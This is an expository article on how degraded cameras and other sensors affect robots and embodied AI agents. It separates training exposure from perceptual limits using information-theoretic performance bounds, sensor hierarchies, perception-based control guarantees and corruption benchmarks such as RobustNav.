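# Robots and other embodied AI agents with degraded sensors: separating the effect of training from the limits of perception

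## Degraded sensors and the two explanations of failure

An embodied agent is an AI system that senses a physical or simulated world and acts in it, so that its actions change what it senses next. Examples include robots, self-driving vehicles and virtual robots that move through simulated buildings. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan et al., 2020) describes a shift in AI research toward such agents and away from fixed collections of images. Embodied agents depend on cameras, depth sensors and similar instruments, which degrade in ordinary use when a lens gets dirty, a room goes dark or a cable works loose. Sensor degradation means any change that makes a sensor's output noisier, poorer, intermittent or absent. Agents usually perform worse when their sensors degrade, but the reason is often hard to identify.

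*Beyond Decoupled Control* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a simulated humanoid robot that had ten seconds to walk across open floor to a goal between 2.2 and 4.3 metres ahead. GR00T, a vision-language-action model (VLA), generated its movements. A VLA is a network trained on robot demonstrations to map images and an instruction to movements. The robot reached the goal on 12 of 15 routes with clear camera images, but on only 7 with heavy artificial defocus. On 6 routes it advanced less than half a metre.

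A result like this has two possible explanations. The network may have failed because it was trained on sharp images and the blurred ones were unfamiliar, which can cause serious errors even when the image still shows what the robot needs. Or the blur may have removed information about edges and distances that no network could recover, however it was trained. Training on blurred images should help in the first case, while the second calls for a better sensor, an additional one, or an easier task.

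The experimenters also replaced the robot's camera image with a uniform grey rectangle, and the robot reached 11 goals. The rectangle contains no information about the room, so lost information cannot explain why the robot did worse with the blurred image. A second copy of GR00T, which the researchers fine-tuned on the same demonstrations with a different data order and optimisation recipe, reached 11 goals under the same blur and never stalled.

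Missing information also had an effect, but on a different measurement. With the grey image, the first robot's average maximum drift from the straight line grew from 0.28 to 0.50 metres, which suggests that the camera had been helping it stay on course. The number of goals reached barely reflected this, because every route began with the robot facing its goal. A recorded walking pattern, replayed without a camera, also reached 12 of 15. With only 15 routes, a difference of one or two goals means little.

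### What a sensor reports and what it leaves out

Three terms make the distinction between the two explanations exact. The state is the actual condition of the agent and its surroundings at a given moment, including where the robot stands, how its joints are bent, and where the walls are. An observation is what the sensors report about that state. A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that turns the agent's observations into actions without direct access to the state.

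Robots have two broad kinds of sensing. Proprioception covers the robot's own joints, motion and balance, and exteroception covers the world outside its body, for example through a camera or depth sensor. Either can degrade, and a robot with a blank camera may still sense its own legs well.

In *11.1.1 Sensors*, a textbook section on robot planning, LaValle (2020) treats a sensor as a mapping *h* from the set of possible states *X* to a set of possible observations *Y*. Usually many states produce the same observation, so from a single reading the agent can tell only which group of states it is in. A sensor that gives every state its own reading loses no information, however odd the readings look. The grey rectangle turned the robot's camera into a null sensor, which always gives the same reading and so puts all states into a single group.

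*Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (2022) defines two sensors as equivalent if they divide the states into the same groups. If one sensor's groups subdivide another's, the finer sensor can simulate the coarser one. Degradation therefore destroys information when it merges groups. If it leaves the groups unchanged, it alters only the form of the information, and a policy could in principle learn to read the new form.

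Many real degradations both change the form of the sensor's information and destroy some of it. One test in *Beyond Decoupled Control* multiplies every pixel value by 1.8 and caps the result at 255, the maximum. Original values of 141 or less remain distinguishable from one another, so only their form has changed. All higher values become 255, which erases the differences between them.

The table applies the test to the main kinds of degradation. Each verdict applies to a single reading from the affected sensor, because an agent can sometimes recover the missing information by remembering earlier readings or moving to a new position.

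| Degradation | What happens to the reading | Information destroyed, or only its form changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random errors alter pixels or distances | Destroys some; averaging several readings can recover part of it |
| Blur, from motion or poor focus | Neighbouring pixels run together | Destroys fine detail in practice; the coarse layout survives |
| Darkness | Pixel values shrink | Mild dimming mostly changes the form; deep darkness with sensor noise destroys detail |
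| Occlusion, by dirt, a crack or an object | Something covers part of the image | Destroys whatever lies behind the covered part |
| Lost frames | Whole images go black or fail to arrive | Destroys everything in those frames |
| Low resolution or coarse rounding | Nearby points or values become one | Destroys small differences |
| Narrow view | The edges of the scene drop out | Destroys what lay at the edges |
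| Wrong calibration or a shifted camera | The scene appears in the wrong place or at the wrong scale | Mostly changes the form, if the error is constant and the scene stays in view |
| Missing sensor | The reading is blank or constant | Destroys everything that sensor supplied |

The size of a disturbance is a poor guide to the damage it does. LaValle's textbook section gives the example of a sensor that reports only whether a number is odd or even. If interference may add one to the number before the sensor reads it, and nothing is known about how often this happens, the reading is worthless even though the disturbance is as small as it could be.

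The effect of a degraded sensor also depends on what the task requires. LaValle (2009), in *Filtering and Planning in Information Spaces*, recommends starting from the task and working out which facts about the world it requires. His example is the pressure pad at the entrance to a parking garage, which works well with only one bit of information, even though the make, speed and exact position of the car remain unknown. By the same reasoning, a degraded sensor can lose a great deal of information without impairing an agent's performance, provided that the lost information was irrelevant to the task.

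The opposite combination, a large failure with little apparent loss of information, occurs in manipulation. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the success rate of VLAs fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes in factors such as the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position. A camera that has moved a little generally still shows the objects on the table, so unfamiliarity seems the more likely cause, although a new angle can also hide something. Blur, by contrast, is often suspected of removing information. *Skytopia* (2026), a study of drone navigation with a single camera, found that motion blur harmed its system more than lighting changes or added noise did. Its explanation is that blur weakens the boundaries and the matching points between images on which spatial reasoning depends. This is plausible, but we would equally expect a finished system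 to do worse if the images were merely unfamiliar.

### Exposure, capacity, ability and compensation

Training exposure means the kinds and amount of degraded input an agent received during training. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in training and those in use. Sensor degradation can cause one, as can a new building or different furniture. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) recommends that researchers measure and report how much experience an agent has had of the test environment beforehand. Researchers need the same information about degraded sensors, because in both cases a score means something different for an agent that has practised.

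An agent's perceptual capacity for a task is the best performance that the information from its sensors allows, whatever network it uses and whatever it has learned. This capacity depends on the task as well as the sensors, so a camera too blurred for reading a label may be adequate for walking down a corridor.

Model ability, meaning what an agent's architecture, size and general skill let it extract from a given input, sits between exposure and capacity. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLAs on the same simulated manipulation tasks under the same disturbances. With clean input, TBD-VLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 each succeeded on more than 92% of attempts. At the strongest motion blur, TBD-VLA kept about 68% of its normal success, while OpenVLA-OFT kept 2.2% and π0.5 kept 0.5%. All three models faced the same tasks and blur, so a limit in the images cannot explain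 why two of them failed almost completely. But the models also differ in their training data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of exposure.

High scores on clean input do not predict which model will perform well on degraded input. *SpikingNav* (2026) compared a conventional neural network with a spiking one, whose units send signals as brief pulses, on a navigation task. The conventional network did better with clean images, but the spiking network did better under several corruptions, with a clear advantage under motion blur, defocus and a cracked lens.

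Learned compensation means making up for a poor sensor by using memory or another sense, or by moving to get a better view. Another sense can help a great deal. In Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues' *RobustNav* (2021), simulated dirt and water on the lens cut a navigator's success from 98.8% to 33.6% when it had only a colour camera for vision. A navigator that also had an undamaged depth sensor succeeded 98.9% of the time under the same conditions. The researchers guess that agents with a depth sensor rely much less on colour in the first place.

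An agent that compensates for a degraded sensor is still working within its perceptual capacity. If it turns its body to see what a narrow camera misses, it uses information that its sensors could always have supplied, given the right movements. A single degraded image is therefore not enough to determine an embodied agent's perceptual capacity, though it might be for a system that only labels photographs.

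### The tasks

Most of the evidence comes from five kinds of task. In point-goal navigation (PointNav), the agent must reach a coordinate, such as a spot five metres ahead and two to the left, in a building it has not seen before. In the version that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used, the agent has a position sensor and compass. It moves in steps of 25 centimetres and turns of 30 degrees, and it must be within 20 centimetres of the goal when it declares that it has finished. Because the position sensor supplies the direction of the goal, the agent uses the camera mainly to find a way around walls and furniture.

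Object-goal navigation (ObjectNav) asks the agent to find any example of a named category, such as a chair. Batra and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the agent deliberately stops at a place where its body can stand, close to the object (they suggest one metre), with the object in view or at least visible from that place. The task relies much more on vision, since the agent has to recognise the object and has no coordinate to head for. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' colour-camera agent succeeded in only 31% of attempts even with clean images.

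In instruction following (vision-and-language navigation in the literature), a person describes a route in ordinary words and the agent must match the description to what it sees. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tests both instruction following and object search, corrupting the colour image, the depth image and the wording.

Manipulation tasks involve moving objects, usually with an arm and gripper, and an automatic check of the final arrangement typically determines whether an attempt succeeded. Chen and colleagues used 40 of these tasks, and their list of degradations includes a shifted camera and the loss of proprioception.

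Walking has no goal object and often no destination. In the hardware trials of *PROOF* (2026), a legged robot succeeds if it keeps moving normally at the commanded speed without failing. The stair trials raise the same puzzle as the blurred humanoid. At one metre per second, motion blur in the depth images cut success to two of five trials, but the robot still succeeded in all five when the depth images were entirely blank.

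### Success rate and SPL

The success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent completes the task. It is easy to understand but leaves out a lot, including how many steps the agent took. On a real robot, Jiang and colleagues compared a navigator that uses only a colour camera with ETPNav, which also uses depth. Each needed 25 steps to reach the goal in clean conditions. When the colour image intermittently went black, the colour-only navigator failed, while ETPNav reached the goal in 52 steps, a slowdown that would not change its success rate.

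Anderson and colleagues therefore proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL, which gives credit for each success in proportion to how direct the route was:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of attempts and the sum runs over all of them. For attempt i, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that succeeds half the time, always by the shortest path, has an SPL of 0.5. So does an agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary. An agent that succeeds half the time and walks twice as far as necessary has an SPL of 0.25.

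Batra and colleagues list the weaknesses of SPL. A near miss scores zero, the same as an agent that never moved. Scores vary widely when an agent tends to stop near the edge of the permitted zone. Turning on the spot doesn't lower the score, because it adds nothing to the length of the path. An agent that copes with a narrow or dirty camera by constantly stopping to look around can therefore take a long time without losing any SPL.

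To compare agents of different strength, researchers often use a retention score, which is an agent's performance under degradation divided by its performance on clean input. This can give a quite different comparison from subtracting one from the other. Severe defocus lowered the success rates of Chattopadhyay and colleagues' colour-camera agents by 23 percentage points in PointNav and 26 in ObjectNav. But the PointNav agent retained 77% of its clean success, while the ObjectNav agent, which had started from 31%, retained 16%. Jiang and colleagues caution that the score becomes uninformative for agents that rarely succeed even on clean input.

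### Dividing the drop in two

None of these measures separates unfamiliar input from missing information. For that one needs at least one more agent, trained on the degraded input. Write R(a,b) for the success of an agent trained under condition a and tested under condition b, with c for clean and d for degraded. The drop that a standard robustness test reports is R(c,c) − R(c,d): an agent trained on clean input, tested first with clean sensors and then with degraded ones. It divides as follows:

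R(c,c) − R(c,d) = [R(d,d) − R(c,d)] + [R(c,c) − R(d,d)]

The exposure gap is the difference in performance between two agents tested on the same degraded input, one trained on that degradation and the other on clean input. The residual gap is the shortfall that remains when an agent is both trained and tested with the degraded sensor, compared with an agent that had clean input throughout.

Suppose an agent trained on clean images succeeds in 90% of attempts with a clean camera and 40% with a blurred one. Suppose also that an agent trained on blurred images succeeds in 75% of attempts with the blurred camera. Blurring the camera lowers the first agent's success rate by 50 percentage points. The exposure gap accounts for 35 of those points (75 − 40), and the residual gap accounts for the other 15 (90 − 75).

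The exposure gap covers both getting used to blurred images and learned compensation. An agent trained with a bad camera can learn to slow down, to turn and look again, or to rely on another sensor.

The residual gap measures the sensor's limit only if retraining was as good as possible. The equation holds for any value of R(d,d), because that term cancels. If a hurried retraining in the invented example had reached only 60%, the residual gap would have doubled to 30 points with no change in the camera.

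Chattopadhyay and colleagues fine-tuned their colour-camera PointNav agent in the degraded target environments, with full feedback on the task. Severe defocus had cut success from 98.8% to 75.9%, and fine-tuning raised it to 97.2%. The exposure gap therefore accounts for 21.3 of the 22.9 points lost, and the residual gap for 1.6. Blur this severe evidently left enough information in the image for the agent to get around furniture. Halving the camera's field of view, from 79 to 39.5 degrees, cut success to 42.5%, and fine-tuning raised it only to 72.9%, which gives an exposure gap of 30.4 points and a residual gap of 25.9.

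Those 25.9 points may partly reflect too little fine-tuning rather than the narrow view itself. The fine-tuning lasted about 166,000 steps, against roughly 75 million frames of original training, and the researchers call its results an "anecdotal upper bound" on what that budget could achieve. An agent with a narrow camera can turn to see what it is missing, and it may have needed longer to learn to do so. The fine-tuning also gave the agent practice in the target environments, so some of the recovery may have come from that practice rather than from exposure to the degradation.

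## Theoretical limits that a sensor sets on performance

Chattopadhyay and colleagues' narrow-camera result did not establish whether the sensor or too little retraining caused the poor performance. Showing what a sensor rules out requires a performance ceiling that no policy can exceed, regardless of network size or training time. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control* (Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli, 2022) derives such a ceiling from information theory. The method requires only a mathematical description of the task and the sensor, not a trained agent.

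### The bound for a single decision

Suppose a robot must choose between two doors. The goal is equally likely to be behind either, and a sensor indicates the correct door 80% of the time. The robot scores 1 for the correct door and 0 for the wrong one, so its expected reward equals its success rate.

The calculation starts with the best reward available without any sensing. For each action *a*, one averages the reward over all the states *s* that the robot might be in, and then takes the highest average:

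B = maxₐ E[r(s, a)]

Here B is 0.5, since a blind robot can only guess.

The mutual information I(o; s) is the average amount by which an observation *o* reduces uncertainty about the state *s*. Before the reading, the robot has one bit of uncertainty, as with a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. After the reading, it is 80% sure, which leaves −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the reading provides about 0.28 bits of information.

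To convert information into reward, the method uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one success rate *p* lies from another, *q*:

D(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The divergence is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they separate. Its inverse, D⁻¹(q | c), is the largest *p* between 0 and 1 that keeps D(p‖q) at or below *c* bits. If R* is the highest expected reward that any policy can achieve, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

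R* ≤ D⁻¹(B | I(o; s))

For the two doors, the limit is the largest success rate whose divergence from 0.5 is no more than 0.28 bits, which is exactly 0.8. The robot can reach this limit by always trusting its sensor, so further training would not raise its success rate.

The proof compares the real task with an imaginary one in which the readings are shuffled so that they no longer depend on the state. No policy can beat the blind reward B in the shuffled task. The mutual information between readings and state measures how much the two tasks differ. A policy only processes its readings, and by the data-processing inequality, processing cannot make the two tasks easier to tell apart than they are from the raw readings. The mutual information therefore limits how far the real reward can exceed B.

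The bound depends on the task through B and on the sensor through I. Majumdar and colleagues give the example of a drone flying among obstacles. If the obstacles always leave the same path clear, B is already high and a very poor depth sensor is enough. If the gaps could be anywhere, the same sensor may severely limit the drone's performance.

Adding noise to a sensor can't raise this kind of ceiling. *Finite Reliability Representations* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) proves that additional independent noise never makes two possible situations easier to tell apart using the next reading. If random interference flipped the door sensor's answer 10% of the time, its accuracy would fall from 80% to 74%. Intuitively, an agent with the clean sensor could always add the noise itself. So if an agent trained and tested with a noisy sensor outperforms one trained and tested with the clean version, the difference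 must come from the training. The paper also shows that noise in a robot's movements can limit performance, so a robot with slipping wheels may perform imperfectly even with perfect sight.

### Repeated readings and memory

Most embodied agents receive many readings before they have to decide. Whether the extra readings help depends on whether their errors are independent. The table extends the two-door example, treating each set of readings as one combined observation.

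| What the robot receives | Information (bits) | Bound on success | Best achievable success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reading | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| One reading, correct 80% of the time | 0.28 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Three readings with independent errors | 0.59 | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| Three readings with the same fault | 0.28 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

When errors are independent, the robot's best policy is to follow the majority of the three readings. All three are correct with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are correct with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is correct with probability 0.896. In the last row, the sensor has a 20% chance of having a fault that makes it point to the wrong door every time. The three readings then always agree, so the second and third add no information.

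Memory therefore helps against passing noise, such as random errors that change between camera frames, but not against a lasting fault. An action may still help with such a fault. If the robot could first point its sensor at a pair of doors whose contents it already knew, it would learn whether the sensor was reversed and could then choose correctly every time.

An agent can also fall short of its perceptual capacity because it has too little memory. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) calculates this loss for a family of partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts without seeing the full state. After the first step, a controller with *m* bits of memory acts correctly with probability

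q + (1 − q) × 2ᵐ/K

where K is the number of distinct memories needed for perfect performance and *q* is the probability it would approach if its memory were negligible compared with K. If K is 8 and *q* is 0.5, one bit of memory gives 62.5% and three bits give 100%. The sensor is the same in both cases, so the shortfall with one bit is a matter of model ability.

### Extending the bound to many steps

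In a task with several decisions, today's action affects tomorrow's state and what the sensors will then report. Majumdar and colleagues handle this by dynamic programming, which starts at the last decision and works backwards. Let T be the number of decisions, numbered from 0, and let Uₜ be an upper bound on the total reward from decision *t* onwards. After the last decision there is nothing left to earn, so U_T = 0. For each earlier decision,

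Uₜ = (T − t) × D⁻¹( maxₐ(E[rₜ] + Uₜ₊₁) / (T − t) | I(oₜ; sₜ) )

The term inside the maximum is the reward the robot expects if it takes action *a* without using its sensor, plus the bound already computed for the remaining steps. Dividing by T − t, the number of decisions left, scales this total to between 0 and 1, as the inverse requires, and multiplying by T − t afterwards restores the scale. To calculate how much information each reading provides, the method predicts where the robot could be after every possible sequence of earlier actions. The final bound, U₀, applies to every policy, including those that remember all past readings.

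The recursion can be much looser than the bound for one decision. Suppose the robot waits one step before choosing a door and receives an independent reading at each step. Its best success rate is still 0.8, because it has to guess when the two readings disagree. The recursion gives a bound of 1.41, which is uninformative because a success rate can't exceed 1. This is partly because it counts the second reading's full 0.28 bits, even though that reading partly repeats the first, and partly because it includes a possible reward at both steps, when only the second can earn one. Treating the two readings as a single observation gives a more useful bound of 0.88.

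### Three test problems and a comparison of depth sensors

Majumdar and colleagues tested their bounds against policies that they could run. The simplest test was a corridor with five positions, including a goal and a pool of lava. The robot earned 1 for each step at the goal, 0 for each step in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere, over five steps. The task needs no sensing, since moving left once and then right twice leads to the goal from every safe starting point. This fixed sequence earns 3.425 on average, just under the bound of 3.5 that the method gave for a sensor that reported positions at random. For sensors that carried some information, they compared the bound with the exact optimum, which a solver can find for a problem this small. The bounds were reasonably close and took about 0.2 seconds to compute, compared with 20 seconds for the exact solution. Replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence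 with other measures of difference tightened the bounds, and the best choice depended on how accurate the sensor was.

In the second problem, a robot slides along the ground to stay beneath a falling ball, using noisy readings of the ball's relative position and velocity. No fixed sequence of movements works well, because the ball is as likely to drift left as right. With a perfect sensor, a conventional planning controller scored above the upper bound for any controller using a sensor with a noise scale of 1, which corresponds to a typical error of half a metre in horizontal position. Noise of that size therefore lowers the best performance the robot can achieve with any controller.

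The third problem is closest to the experiments on degraded sensors. Six cylindrical obstacles stand at random positions in front of a robot, which chooses one of ten preset paths using a depth sensor that measures the distance to the nearest surface along separate rays. The reward is 1 if the robot gets through without a collision and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is the probability of a safe passage. In one comparison, each ray had a 5% chance of missing an obstacle, and the remaining distance readings had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. A neural network with a 50-ray sensor reached a success rate of about 0.86, while the upper bound for any policy with a 5-ray sensor was 0.79.

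The bound of 0.79 applies to every network that anyone might train on the five rays. For the 50-ray sensor, one successful policy is enough, because the sensor's perceptual capacity must be at least as high as any score a policy has reached with it. The two capacities therefore differ by at least about 0.07. Comparing two trained networks could not have established this difference, because a five-ray network that scored 0.75 might only have needed more examples or a better design. The bound is estimated from random samples and holds with 95% confidence.

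Varying other properties of the sensor produced similar differences. A network whose distance readings had a typical error of 0.1 metres outperformed the bound for errors of 0.4 metres. Another, whose sensor had a range of 1.5 metres, outperformed the bound for a range of 0.9 metres.

A score of 0.78 from the 50-ray network would not have ruled out a difference between the sensors, because the network could have been poor or the bound too high. A high bound also does not prove that a sensor is adequate.

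### How tight the bounds are and where they apply

A bound can be too high because mutual information counts everything a reading reveals, whether or not the task can use it. If the goal in the two-door example were instead behind the left door 90% of the time, a sensor that is right 80% of the time should never change which door the robot chooses, because the goal is more likely to be on the left even when the sensor points right. The best success rate is therefore 0.90, the same as without a sensor. But the reading still carries about 0.10 bits, so the bound is 0.99.

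The limit given by the earlier method is also loose, for a different reason, when a controller works well. Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, point out that the method computes the information in each reading for a robot that acts without feedback. Such a robot wanders widely, so its readings vary a great deal and seem highly informative. A good controller keeps the robot close to its target, where each reading provides less information. The method therefore overestimates the information the controller receives.

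Their new bound works with costs, such as distance from a planned route, and gives a minimum that no controller can go below. If J* is the lowest achievable expected cost and I is a limit on the total information from the sensor, then for every positive number β

J* ≥ minᵤ Fᵦ(u) − I/β, where Fᵦ(u) = −(1/β) log E[exp(−β × cost)]

Here *u* is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, and the expectation is over the random disturbances to the robot. The term I/β limits how much the sensor can improve performance. Any value of β gives a valid bound, so one uses the value that makes the bound highest.

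Pacelli and Theodorou derive a limit on the information from the cost itself. To keep its cost down to J, a controller must keep the robot near its target, which limits the information the sensor readings can carry. That limit implies a minimum cost, Φ(J). A lower J means less information and so a higher Φ(J). The true optimum therefore cannot be lower than the single value at which J = Φ(J). Unlike the 2022 method, this one allows continuous actions and unbounded costs.

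On a one-dimensional control problem with a known optimum, the new lower bound was more than half of the optimal cost when the sensor's noise had a standard deviation of about 2, and more than 80% at about 10. However, sensors this noisy are nearly useless for this problem. Without any control, the state has a standard deviation of only about 0.3, so even with a sensor error of 2, the best controller does little better than a blind one. On a simulated car following a figure of eight, with a position sensor accurate to about 0.1, the bound was only about 10% of the cost of a standard controller. A variant that used the information available to an uncontrolled car gave a negative bound, which is uninformative because costs are never negative. The new method is a clear improvement, but its bounds are still weak for good sensors, and a mildly degraded camera may well be a good sensor for its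 task.

Calculating the bounds also requires a model of the sensor. For continuous readings, Majumdar and colleagues must be able to calculate how probable any given reading is in any given state. This is feasible for a handful of distance measurements, but for a camera with mud on its lens it would mean assigning a probability to every possible image of every possible scene. A wrong model gives a wrong bound. Someone who assumed that the errors in the three door readings were independent, when the readings shared a fault, would conclude that the robot could reach 0.896 when it can only reach 0.8. The researchers leave inaccurate sensor models to future work.

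Long tasks add a computational problem, because the multi-step method goes through every sequence of actions. Two actions over five steps make 32 sequences, but four actions over 100 steps make more than 10⁶⁰. Researchers have computed these bounds only for small problems, none of which involves a navigator that sees photographic images of a building. Majumdar and colleagues mention the dispute over driving with cameras alone as a motivation but do not compute a bound for it.

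### Ranking sensors without a task

An older line of work compares sensors without calculating rewards, by checking whether one divides the states finely enough to simulate the other. *Sensor Lattices* (LaValle, 2019) arranges all possible sensor models into a hierarchy on this basis, with a sensor that always gives the same reading at the bottom and one that distinguishes every state at the top.

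The hierarchy makes some sensors easy to compare. If a 50-ray depth sensor includes the same five directions as a 5-ray one, an agent can simulate the smaller sensor by ignoring the other 45 readings. The larger sensor is therefore never worse for any task, provided that the agent uses it well. But the hierarchy doesn't show whether the extra rays help, which the bound of 0.79 established for the obstacle course.

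When a sensor is noisy, one state can produce several readings, so the groups of states that can produce the same reading overlap. *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred* (Zhang and Shell, 2021) therefore represents sensors by overlapping sets of states.

What a robot can do with a sensor also depends on how it can move. *On Comparing the Power of Mobile Robots* (O'Kane and LaValle) therefore compares whole robots, each a combination of sensors and means of movement, using their information states, which summarise what each robot has sensed and done so far. In *Dominance and equivalence for sensor-based agents* (O'Kane and LaValle, 2007), one robot dominates another if it can in effect simulate it. For example, a robot with a single forward-facing distance sensor can turn on the spot and collect the same measurements as a robot with a ring of such sensors, as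 long as nothing around it moves in the meantime. Such simulation is a formal version of learned compensation, and because it depends on movement, ranking sensors alone can mislead.

The resulting order is only partial, and Majumdar and colleagues note that most pairs of sensors cannot be compared in this way. For example, a sharp camera with a narrow view can distinguish two labels that look identical to a blurred camera with a wide view, but the blurred camera can detect a wall that lies outside the narrow view. Neither can simulate the other, so neither ranks higher. Most practical choices between degraded sensors are of this kind and can be settled only for a specific task.

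### Guarantees for learned perception

The bounds assume the best possible policy and determine what the sensor allows. Theories of learned perception instead assume that the images contain the necessary information, and focus on whether the agent has learned to extract it. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) study a vehicle whose dynamics are linear and fully known. The vehicle estimates its position from camera images using a function learned from examples.

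Their guarantee combines two inequalities. Let *e* be the largest error in the estimated position, and *d* the greatest distance between the vehicle and the positions it visited in training. If the error is at most e₀ at the training positions, and grows by at most S for each metre away from them, then

e ≤ e₀ + S × d

The error also affects where the vehicle goes. If perfect perception would keep it within d₀ of the training positions, and the controller turns each metre of error into at most *g* metres of extra deviation, then

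d ≤ d₀ + g × e

Each quantity can increase the other. A bad estimate steers the vehicle into less familiar territory, where the estimates get worse. Substituting one inequality into the other gives

e ≤ (e₀ + S × d₀) / (1 − S × g)

as long as S × g is less than 1. Suppose e₀ is 0.1 metres, d₀ is 0.2 metres and S is 0.5. A cautious controller with *g* = 1 keeps the error below 0.4 metres. With *g* = 1.8 the limit rises to 2 metres, and at *g* = 2 the guarantee disappears. The vehicle must also stay within the region around the training data where the estimate of S is valid. This caution is sometimes unavoidable: the researchers construct systems that become unstable as soon as *g* reaches 1/S.

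In the experiments, the vehicle followed a fixed route using either simple synthetic images or dashboard views from the driving simulator CARLA. Controllers designed to satisfy the condition stayed near the training data. Two standard designs, which treated the camera's position estimates as ordinary measurements, drifted away from that data until perception and control both failed. The sensor and the learned perception were the same in each comparison, so the failures came from the controller leading the vehicle into unfamiliar views, which shows that an embodied agent can cause its own distribution shift even when its camera works properly.

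High average accuracy in perception does not guarantee that a controller will keep a system stable. Dean and Recht (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, construct an unstable system whose perception is perfect throughout its normal range except at a single point, which it mistakes for the origin. On a route chosen to pass through that point, the error pushes the system out of the range where its perception works, and it never returns. They conclude that a guarantee must cover the error at every point the agent may visit, which requires dense training data. In their main result, the bound on the controller's suboptimality shrinks in proportion to (1/N)^(1/(p+4)), where N is the number of training samples and *p* is the number of state dimensions the camera must measure. Halving this bound takes 64 times as much data for a position in two dimensions, and 1,024 times as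 much for a full position and orientation in three.

Dean and Recht assume that each camera pose produces a unique image, so that perfect perception is possible in principle. Severe blur or darkness can break this assumption, and then no amount of data makes perfect perception possible. With milder damage, such as a dirty lens, a vehicle in a familiar position gets an unfamiliar image, so an error rate measured through a clean lens no longer applies. Guarantees based on the unique-image assumption or on a measured error rate therefore don't cover a sensor that changes after training, unless the training data included the change or someone can separately limit the error it causes.

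Training on more varied data makes a controller more robust but limits its accuracy under normal conditions. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves that this trade-off exists when the controller relies on perception learned from a finite set of examples. A controller that fits its training conditions as accurately as possible tends to perform poorly when the sensor's errors differ from those in training. An agent trained on both clean and degraded images may therefore score lower on each kind than an agent trained on that kind alone, and its shortfall on the degraded images would then overstate the loss caused by the sensor.

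## Tests that degrade the sensors of a trained agent

Most evidence about degraded sensors comes from a simpler experiment, because nobody has a usable probability model of a muddy camera in an unfamiliar building. Researchers take a trained agent, corrupt its input and measure how much worse it performs. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, uses a typical protocol in which each policy is a fixed checkpoint (a saved copy of a trained network) and receives no information about the fault. This measures the total drop in performance, R(c,c) − R(c,d), without separating it into the exposure gap and the residual gap.

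### RobustNav

Chattopadhyay and colleagues established the model for navigation tests in 2021. They trained agents on clean images in 60 simulated apartments and tested them in 15 others under seven visual corruptions: dirt or water on the lens (spatter), motion blur, defocus, speckle noise, low light, a cracked lens and a narrow field of view. Researchers still use these corruptions, for example in *SpikingNav*.

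The colour-camera PointNav agent still succeeded in about 94% of attempts in the worst low light and 96% under the worst motion blur, but a cracked lens cut success to 82%, speckle noise to 67% and spatter to 34%. With spatter, the agent reached 75% of the goals within about 2.3 metres but only 10% of those more than 4.4 metres away, so a different mix of goal distances would have given a different average.

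Corruptions that ruin one visual task may do little harm to another. The agent's visual network was originally trained to label photographs, and on that task defocus cut its accuracy from 70% to 9%, while spatter cut it to 20%. When navigating, however, the agent performed much better with defocus than with spatter.

Adding an undamaged depth sensor almost eliminated the problem in PointNav. With both sensors, the agent succeeded in at least 95% of attempts under every visual corruption except the narrow view, where it succeeded in 89%. The benefit was smaller in ObjectNav, where the agent with both sensors succeeded in 36% of attempts on clean input, 19% to 24% under most corruptions, and 10% with the narrow view. Depth readings show where the walls are, which is most of what PointNav requires from vision, but they are less useful for finding an apple or a mug.

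Chattopadhyay and colleagues also found that corruption made the agents collide more often. In ObjectNav, it also made them worse at stopping. They declared success too early or failed to stop when the object was in range. Under defocus combined with a slight sideways drift in its movements, the colour-camera agent succeeded in only 4.6% of attempts. Ending each attempt automatically as soon as the object came into range raised success by 13.9 percentage points, compared with 7.1 points in clean conditions, so many of the failures came after the agent had found its way to the object.

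The researchers then tried some standard remedies, including data augmentation, which here meant randomly cropping, shifting and recolouring the training images. This raised success with the narrow view from 42.5% to 71.7%, almost the rate reached by fine-tuning with the narrow camera, but it lowered success under spatter to 23.9%.

Another remedy was self-supervised adaptation, in which the agent keeps learning in the degraded environment without feedback on whether it reaches its goals. Instead, it practises a substitute exercise, such as working out how far an image is rotated. For an agent trained with this exercise, adaptation raised success under spatter from 23% to 61%. With a different exercise, predicting which action had led from one image to the next, adaptation lowered success even with clean images, from 98% to 37%.

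Spatter also shows that the size of a drop in success is a poor guide to its cause. It hides part of the image and did more damage than any other visual corruption. But fine-tuning on spattered images, with full feedback on the task, raised success to 91.8%, recovering 58 of the 65 points lost. The narrow view caused a smaller drop, but fine-tuning left 26 points of it unrecovered. From the original agent's scores alone, one would probably have guessed that spatter was the more serious limit on the sensor.

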